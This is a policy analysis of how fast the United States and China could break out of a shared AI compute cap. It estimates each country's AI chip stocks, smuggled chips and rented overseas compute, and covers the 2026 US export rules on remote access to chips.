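# Asymmetric AI Breakout Capacity Between the United States and China

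## What breakout under a shared compute cap means

A shared compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that the United States and China may each hold or use for advanced AI. Breakout means abandoning the cap, openly or once the other side has noticed, and building AI beyond what it permits as fast as possible. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break out and having a working AI system at an agreed forbidden level. It depends on a country's breakout capacity: its chips, factories, electricity and researchers, and how firmly its government can direct industry. The two countries are very unequal in these respects. No such cap exists, so any breakout time is an estimate, and the assumptions behind it usually matter more than the number.

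### How chips, computation and researchers make a model

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the best performance of its day. Its developer produces it in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters (hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves) until it does well on a large body of data. Pre-training forms the general model, and post-training adapts it to particular kinds of work. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time.

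AI computation runs on specialized chips called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside each processor feed it data. A frontier run takes thousands of accelerators working together. Because accelerators differ a good deal in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated speed of a single Nvidia H100, which is 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Real runs achieve only a share of the rated speed, called the utilization, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

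Researchers' work determines how much capability a given amount of computation produces. Scher and colleagues rely on a historical estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the network design behind present language models, alone cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

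The cap uses compute as a proxy for capability because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance. The chips are also expensive and specialized, and they come from few suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones. But a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run at the limit would after two years do what had taken nine times the compute when the limit began.

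### Breakout time in the Iran deal

Writers on AI took the idea of breakout time from nuclear policy, where it refers more narrowly to the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, sets that amount at about 27 kilograms, as one of its former senior officials explained in The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*.

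Breakout time became famous through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers. In the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the Obama administration put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and undertook to extend it to at least one year, for at least ten years, through physical limits. Iran would reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, with 5,060 of them enriching. It would also cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 and enrich to no more than 3.67 percent. The one-year breakout time was calculated from these limits, and the agreement "does not explicitly mandate such a timeline", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*.

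Supporters defended the twelve-month breakout time as a buffer in which other governments could respond if Iran raced to build a bomb, while critics complained that it was too short and would last only a decade. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) is a good corrective to both views. Breakout time is only the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb, and building the weapon takes longer. In a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020, Iran was six months from having enough enriched uranium and about two years from having a weapon. Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent. Iran's fell sharply in 2019 and 2020, but the association saw no sign that the country's leaders had decided to build a bomb.

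Estimates of nuclear breakout time are also less precise than they look. Breakout time depends on how efficient the centrifuges are, how many break, how fast technicians can rearrange them and, above all, how much uranium is already in store. Enriching to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort of reaching weapons grade, so a modest stock at that level cuts out most of the time needed. The Arms Control Association's estimate for Iran in June 2020 ranges from three to six months, even though Iran's programme was among the most closely inspected in the world.

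The United States left the deal in 2018, and by July 2019 inspectors had verified that Iran was exceeding its limits, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough uranium for one bomb, and the Congressional Research Service repeats that estimate in its 2026 edition. The agreement expired in October 2025, but the return of United Nations sanctions had already made it moot, TRT World reported in *Iran says 2015 nuclear pact expired, reaffirms diplomatic aims* (2025).

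### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The two cases share a structure in which a scarce physical input sets the pace, only specialized equipment can produce that input, and limiting it gives the other side time to react.

Iran, however, had no bomb and agreed to give up nearly all its enriched uranium, while large stocks of AI chips already exist and earn money every day by running models for customers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their own plan, a country that decided to break an agreement might use existing chips to reach superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone could stop it. Decommissioning the chips and the supply chain might extend the time needed to a decade or more. The plan keeps the chips anyway because existing AI is economically valuable, and it relies on verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

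Trained models are a second kind of stock, comparable to uranium enriched to 20 percent. A country that holds a strong model can start its breakout from that model, with most of the computation already done. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many had released the parameters openly.

AI breakout also involves feedback, because a capable model can write code and run experiments for its successor, whereas enriched uranium does nothing to improve a centrifuge. A cap that stops progress at a higher level therefore leaves less progress to make during a breakout and provides better tools for making it. The strength of this feedback is disputed. The forecasts that Scher and colleagues cite for when AI will automate AI research have medians between 2028 and 2033.

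Physics also sets the endpoint for a nuclear breakout estimate, and AI has no equivalent of the 27 kilograms. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system, so the forbidden level in any AI breakout estimate is a convention that the two sides, or the analyst, must choose. The Iran deal limited one country's programme, whereas a shared cap limits two countries that are watching each other, so the gap between their breakout times may matter as much as the length of either.

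### Three designs of cap

A training-run cap limits the computation used to train any one model but does not limit chip stocks. Its closest parallel in arms control is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. Both countries can keep buying chips under such a cap, so both breakout times can shrink year after year without either country violating it.

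An equal stock cap sets the same ceiling on chips for both countries, much as the 1991 START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 deployed warheads each. A country above the ceiling has to shed its surplus chips. If the cap lets it store them, as Iran was to do with its surplus centrifuges under monitoring, it would take them back out in a breakout, so the cap equalizes the two countries less than it appears to. If the ceiling is above the smaller stock, the country with fewer chips may also build up to it.

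A proportional freeze holds each country at its existing chip stock, which preserves the ratio between them and requires neither to destroy any chips. SALT I, the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, froze missile launchers in this way. A freeze on AI chips would need more upkeep, because accelerators last only a few years and their replacements are faster. It would have to limit total computing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), because a limit on the number of chips would let computing power grow with every replacement.

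### Two proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which seeks a halt to the development of superintelligence, published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³. The lower limit covers further training of models that predate the agreement (the half-enriched stock). Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. (In the commentary on the same article, these runs need only be reported, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.) Anyone could train freely below 10²². Any cluster of more than 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

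These numbers are presented as best guesses, open to revision. The plan is a training-run cap, and it also bans research into better algorithms because they would weaken the cap over time. One provision is closer to a stock cap. The council that governs the agreement could limit annual chip production, with the stated aim of preventing a country from stockpiling enough chips for a rapid breakout. The draft doesn't specify the limit.

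A shorter proposal, posted on an online forum in September 2026, would first set the breakout time, at two to three years as a bare minimum, and then choose the permitted models and chip holdings to produce it. Breakout here means reaching AI that can improve itself with full autonomy or enable attacks with biological weapons. Estimates of breakout time are poor, so the target is long enough to give confidence that the true figure is at least one year, the time that slow institutions need to react. Chips and models trade off against each other, so a strong permitted model with a given chip limit might leave the same breakout time as a weaker model with twice the chips. If a more efficient training method leaked, the overseers could lower the permitted model level, if necessary by having developers destroy the parameters of their best models.

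Fixing the breakout time is appealing because that is what the other side cares about, but nobody can yet calculate it well. American analysts of the Iranian programme reportedly had a working set of Iran's first-generation centrifuges on which to test their assumptions, and analysts have no equivalent for an AI model that does not exist. The approach also assumes a single skilled, well-funded team. Two states of unequal capacity would have different breakout times under the same limits, so holding both to exactly two years would require different limits for each.

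### The formula

Breakout time is the sum of three stretches of time:

breakout time = decision and assembly delay + C / (N × s × p × u) + finishing work

The middle term is the computing time in seconds. N × s is the number of chips at work, and p × u is the computation each chip performs per second. The computing time is the required computation C divided by the product of the two.

| Term | Meaning | What changes it |
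|---|---|---|
| Decision and assembly delay | Time to decide, free the chips from other work and connect them | The state's command over industry; electric power and data-centre construction |
| C | FLOP needed to reach the forbidden level | Where that level lies; better algorithms; learning from a leader |
| N | Chip stock in H100e | The design of the cap; domestic production; supply from Taiwan; chips held or rented abroad |
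| s | Committed share: the fraction of the stock that goes into one breakout project | The state's power over chip owners; how much ordinary use it will sacrifice |
| p | Speed of one H100 | A constant, though 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles it |
| u | Utilization | Memory, networking, software and engineering skill |
| Finishing work | Post-training, testing and repair after the main computation | Research talent; help from existing AI |

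One way to learn from a leader is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fast-following is the broader practice of studying a leader's models, methods and published results to advance with fewer resources. Export controls, the American and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, mainly affect N.

A calculation by Scher and colleagues can be used to check the middle term. It assumes 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, which gives 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that rate, reaching 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10²⁴ takes two years, as they report. Under the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100e could reach 10²⁴, the draft agreement's threshold, in less than three hours and 10²⁷ in about 117 days. A breakout time therefore means little unless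 the assumed C is stated.

Doubling N, s or u halves the computing time but doesn't change the other two terms. Suppose one country needs one month of computing and its rival, with a tenth of the chips, needs ten. If each also spends three months on assembly and finishing, their breakout times are four months and thirteen, so a tenfold advantage in chips gives roughly a threefold advantage in time. Under an equal stock cap with both countries at the ceiling, N is the same for both, and any gap in breakout time comes from the other terms.

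The formula holds N and C fixed, but both would change in a real breakout. If g more H100e arrive each day, and p is one H100e's speed per day, then the time needed in days, T, satisfies s × p × u × (N × T + g × T²/2) = C. The g × T²/2 term adds little over a few weeks but can exceed N × T over a few years. C would fall as researchers found better methods, and would fall faster if models trained during the breakout helped them, so a calculation with a fixed C overestimates the time.

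## How many AI chips each country has

At the end of 2025, the United States had AI chips equivalent to about 14 million H100s, and China had the equivalent of just under 2 million. Neither government publishes a usable count, so analysts estimate these figures from company accounts, customs records and, for part of the Chinese stock, indictments and press reports. The American figure is fairly reliable, but China's could be anywhere from 1.3 million to 3 million, mostly because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain.

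### From sales to stocks

Most of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources going into AI. In its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, using company revenue, typical prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then converts the totals to H100e. For example, a million seventh-generation TPUs, Google's own accelerators, count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch compares the chips in 8-bit arithmetic, but the ratios are usually similar in 16-bit.

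The researchers trust their Amazon estimates least and their Nvidia estimates most, because Nvidia has disclosed some of its shipments. Most of their 90 percent ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. They don't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this has little effect because most of the world's stock is less than two years old.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these chips were running, because servers take weeks or months to install. If the delay averaged one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation. This falls to about 12 million, the total sold by mid-2025, if the delay averaged two quarters.

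The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch's finding that the rated computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying the earlier count of 12 million H100e by 2.6 gives about 31 million by mid-2026. The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100e, more than the best estimate of China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

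### Why China's share is 5 percent in one estimate and 10 in another

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) combined customs records with data on domestic production and concluded that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Six months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

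The October figure counts chips by the country where they arrive, while the April figure counts them by the company that bought them. This difference has a limited effect for China, since most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The two figures differ mainly because the April figure counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and excludes smuggled ones. Customs records can include some smuggled servers, because Chinese customs may log arrivals whose departure was never logged. The October figure also extends about six months later.

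Adding the missing chips to the April estimate nearly closes the gap. The estimate gives China slightly more than 5 percent of the world's 20 million H100e, or just over 1 million. China's smaller chipmakers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, add about 200,000, and Epoch's median estimate for smuggling adds 660,000. The total is about 1.9 million, or between 9 and 10 percent of the world's AI chips, so the 5 percent figure understates China's share by almost half.

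The American share has been rising. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch import data reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter and so a secondary source. Since the world's stock roughly tripled during 2025, these shares imply that about 68 percent of it, or just under 14 million H100e, was in the United States at the end of that year. Older comparisons are more favorable to China. As late as November 2025, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited Epoch figures of about 70 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China.

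### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

Epoch's researchers began with alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but prosecutors and journalists have surely missed a good deal of smuggling. The researchers assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling is uncovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. They also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells,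 which gave about 700,000. The published estimate combines the two.

So the answer depends heavily on a detection rate that nobody knows. Other estimates are similar, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has a median of 452,000 H100e and a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. It starts from an estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch's grey-market calculation borrows from the same work. These models are also sensitive to individual cases: news of a single American prosecution raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

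Trade records offer a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on known smuggling cases. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $18,000 per H100e, the price implied by the largest alleged smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server holds AI chips. Still, the difference is large for a single route, and it makes the lowest smuggling estimates harder to believe.

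Further cases could still change the estimate for 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed in November 2026 that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had first gone to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025. The United States had tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia earlier that month. This may reduce the future flow of chips but does not affect those already in China.

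### A second count of China's chips

ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria also counted the chips that China bought legally and made at home:

| How China got the chips | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

These add up to about 1.8 million H100e in China, close to the 1.9 million from Epoch's estimates. The count takes many of its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch, so it is only partly independent. ChinaTalk's headline figure is 2.8 million because it also includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

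In the demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated that about 431,000 H100e would be enough to run China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other AI services. Training needs another 128,000 or so. He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any moment, which implies a total fleet of 2.8 million H100e, the same as Zakaria's estimate.

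The match is striking, but it is weak evidence because it depends on the assumed 20 percent. The same method gives 5.6 million H100e at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. Corvino acknowledges this dependence, and he took the figure from conversations and other people's estimates. It also implies that four-fifths of the chips are idle, in transit or not yet online, which is a large share for a country thought to be short of chips.

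### Why unit counts and exaflops mislead

Press reports often count chips, which is a poor measure of computing power. The market research firm IDC found that suppliers shipped 2.008 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips these were. If they were all H20s, a weakened chip designed to comply with export controls, they would add about 100,000 H100e. If they were all smuggled B200s, a leading chip that American rules bar from China, they would add about 1.7 million. The true figure is probably between these extremes, but the unit count alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

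Sources disagree about the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reported that Nvidia's chief executive put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero in May 2026. IDC puts it at 34 percent for the first half of 2026. China received about 18 percent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026, but less than 10 percent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill.

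Chinese officials prefer to give totals in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. Tao reports a total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, given at a government-backed conference that year, and an IDC projection of 1,037 by December. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 from a government speech. The official target for national computing capacity in 2025 was 300 exaflops, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

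These numbers differ in both number format and coverage. The first two are in 16-bit arithmetic and the target is in 32-bit, where operations are more demanding and the same chip performs fewer per second. The format of the 1,590 figure is unclear. Epoch's figures are in 8-bit, where an H100's rated speed is twice its 16-bit speed, so comparing a Chinese 16-bit total with an American 8-bit one would make China's stock look half its real size. The target belongs to a national programme that includes supercomputing centres and ordinary data centres as well as AI facilities, and none of the totals comes with a list of the machines it counts.

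At an H100's 16-bit speed, 1,000 exaflops is roughly a million H100e. IDC's 16-bit projection therefore converts to about 1.05 million H100e, below the low outside estimate of 1.3 million. The 1,590 exaflops figure, if it is also 16-bit, converts to about 1.6 million, within the outside range.

H100e are a better unit than exaflops, but they are still based on a chip's performance on paper. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet its high memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at running a trained model, according to ChinaTalk. H100e therefore understate China's stock for that purpose. Nvidia's newest chips have the same advantage on a much larger scale. Epoch's model rates the GB300 at eight times the older H200 for running AI agents, although its lead in raw operations is far smaller, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. In a test with a real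 model, the GB300 reached only about half the speed Epoch's model predicted. Most of these chips are in American hands, so the American lead would probably be larger than in the H100e totals if a breakout relied on many AI agents to do research. Outsiders also have little evidence of how close Huawei's chips come to their rated speeds.

### Concentration

The chips in a training run have to work together, so a country's total matters less for breakout if its chips are scattered. The American stock is highly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100e, more than twice the middle estimate for all of China.

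Many of the AI chips that American companies own are already in use for other work and are not free for a breakout. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements. OpenAI, which rents its chips, used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute, according to Epoch AI. An American breakout project would therefore start with one developer's share, and it would have to take chips from paying customers to grow much beyond that.

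The gap is even larger between individual data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100e, about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases this estimate on company disclosures and satellite images of the buildings and their cooling equipment. It traces the site's growth from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 and projects 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, two years before Horinger reached that size. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

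According to the breakout formula, Horinger would need about 144 days for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. Colossus 2, with roughly 1.16 million H100e, would need about ten days. The comparison favors Horinger because it assumes that Huawei's chips perform as well in practice as Nvidia's.

China may have larger sites that outsiders haven't found. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is poor and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. American inspectors under a cap would start with the same gap. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's stock. Many arrived in orders of a few hundred, and Nvidia wouldn't repair a large cluster of them. China could try to gather them into a few sites during a breakout, but this would take time, and some of the chips would probably be unusable.

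### Low, middle and high estimates

For the United States, the middle estimate at the end of 2025 is the 14 million H100e implied by the import data. The low estimate, 11 million, leaves out chips still waiting to be installed, assuming a delay of one quarter. A longer delay is unlikely, since CoreWeave, a large cloud company, had cut its installation time to weeks by then. The high estimate, 17 million, counts chips that American companies own anywhere in the world. The five largest owners had about 14.2 million, xAI had about 600,000, and owners whom Epoch doesn't identify had about 4 million more. The estimate includes half of those 4 million, which is a guess at the share owned by American companies.

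The low estimate for China adds the bottom of Epoch's smuggling range to Epoch's ownership figure. The high estimate assumes that all three rows of ChinaTalk's count are at the top of their ranges, which is possible but unlikely. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The mid-2026 figures are the 2025 figures multiplied by 1.55, because the world's stock grew from 20 million to 31 million H100e. They are consistent with the import data, in which the United States has 72 percent of the total and China has a little under 10 percent. They may slightly overstate China's stock. If Huawei's 572,000 chips from the first half of 2026 were all 910Cs, they added about 440,000 H100e. With modest additions from other suppliers, China's stock would then have reached about 2.5 million H100e, not 3 million.

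The middle estimates give the United States about seven times as much AI compute as China. The ratio falls to just under four with the low estimate for the United States and the high one for China, and rises to thirteen in the opposite case.

| Country | Date | Low (million H100e) | Middle (million H100e) | High (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | End of 2025 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
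| United States | Mid-2026 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| China | End of 2025 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| China | Mid-2026 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

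## Compute held abroad or rented

Counting the chips inside each country leaves out the computing power its companies use abroad. Chinese companies probably use around a million H100e abroad, compared with a domestic stock of about 1.9 million at the end of 2025. How much of this overseas computing power would remain available in a breakout depends on who can switch it off.

### Who controls the switch

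Some Chinese companies own data centres abroad. Alibaba's cloud business has six in Malaysia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Because Alibaba controls the machines itself, the United States could not cut off its access by making a cloud provider close its account. The chips would still be running the day after a Chinese breakout unless Malaysia intervened, which it could do by seizing the equipment or cutting off the power. Chinese companies probably own few of the best chips abroad, because since October 2023 American rules have barred exports of advanced chips to any country if they are for a company headquartered in China, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

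Renting from a foreign company seemed to avoid this restriction. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider to use 15,000 B200s (roughly 37,500 H100e), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The provider can close Tencent's account in minutes, and Japanese authorities can order it to. Japan is an American ally, so Tencent should expect to lose these chips at once in a breakout. If the provider is American, Washington can give the order directly, even when the chips are in Asia. The largest known case is a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

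Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres inside the United States. They would lose this compute first in a breakout, because the provider, the courts and the police are all American. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, but if they were cut off, a long contract would at best give them a claim for damages.

### How much Chinese companies rent

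ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1.03 million H100e remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster, and the Oracle–ByteDance site is the largest source of uncertainty. He added ranges for other data centres in Asia, Europe and the United States, based on tender documents and press reports. He also included a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which is as much a guess as the detection rate in the smuggling estimates. A simulation drew values at random from the ranges to produce the total.

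*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts China's rentals between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and subtracted China's own purchases, the chips of companies without a cloud business, and the capacity that leading American AI developers rent. The remainder covers every other customer in the commercial market, so China's share could be far smaller. The lower bound comes from reported Chinese rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Cloud providers don't publish their Chinese customers' share and, as far as King knows, don't report it to the American government either.

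In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that remote access would provide about 24 percent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, with about three-quarters of the overseas capacity in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News. If the other 76 percent is the middle estimate of China's domestic stock in mid-2026, 3 million H100e, the remote share comes to about 950,000 H100e. The three estimates are therefore fairly close, though King and Zakaria both rely on press reports and probably have some of the same gaps.

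Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use this compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that delay is no great obstacle and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad matter more. The reader's argument is stronger, because chips in a training run constantly exchange data with each other but need little contact with the researchers who started the run. A Chinese company can therefore train a whole model in Johor. Distance would mainly make it hard to join Johor and a site in China into one cluster.

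### The American rules

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. It reversed this position in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review calculates that the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about 45 times that size. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer across several buildings. A data centre also needs new authorization if it starts using chips already abroad to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS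 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The deadline is therefore 17 February 2027. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports them. A separate licence requirement covers chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company.

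The rule leaves a large gap because it regulates exports, so it doesn't cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would only allow American cloud providers to report suspected misuse, not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule, so a court challenge could weaken it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate cloud services. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

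Chinese companies are nonetheless taking the US restriction seriously. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models. This is good evidence that Tencent relied on rented chips for training as well as for serving customers.

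### A cut-off, worked through

Suppose a Chinese company has 100,000 H100e at home and rents another 100,000 from an American provider. It decides to break out with a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization. The run takes about 58 days on all 200,000 H100e, assuming generously that the work divides perfectly between the two sites. It takes 117 days on the chips at home alone.

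If the provider cuts the company off on day 30, the run is about half finished. The rest takes another 57 days on the home chips, for a total of 87 days. This assumes that the company has been copying its work home, which is easy. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes in a 16-bit format, and a fast connection can transfer it in under an hour.

The easy copying also makes rented compute more useful to China before a breakout than during one. In a year, the rented half of the company's chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the computation in the breakout run. The company can use this for experiments, training data and whatever models the cap permits, and the provider cannot take the results back. If, for illustration, those results let the company start its breakout from a model that saves 40 percent of the required computation, the home chips could finish in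 70 days instead of 117. In the breakout formula, renting lowers C permanently but adds to N only until the provider cuts off access.

Losing a million rented H100e would cut China's total usable compute from about 2.9 million to 1.9 million H100e and lengthen the computing time by about half. The chips would also be free for other customers. If an American provider owned them, the United States could add them to its own breakout project.

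A secret breakout is a partial exception, since the chips keep working until someone notices. But a large training run on rented chips is hard to hide, because the provider knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, even if it doesn't know what the customer is training.

### If the host refuses

A host government might refuse to cut China off. If one Southeast Asian country let a Chinese project keep using 250,000 H100e, about three times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, the project could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 47 days.

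The host government's stance would matter most if a local company ran the data centre, because that company could keep serving its Chinese customers. An American operator could close the Chinese accounts from its headquarters, and the host would then have to seize the building and get the system working again without the operator's help. BIS has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Such penalties would take months to do much damage, and installed chips don't need new deliveries to keep running, so sanctions would be useful against a 47-day run mainly as a threat beforehand.

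Malaysia's recent behaviour suggests the threat is credible. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related entities. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry responded with an instruction that data-centre operators not serve any of them. Malaysia had strong reasons to comply, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026 and the United States was its largest foreign investor. But dropping seven companies in peacetime is fairly easy. Complying would be harder in a breakout, because China would be applying pressure too and its companies are among the data centres' main customers.

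### American chips on foreign soil

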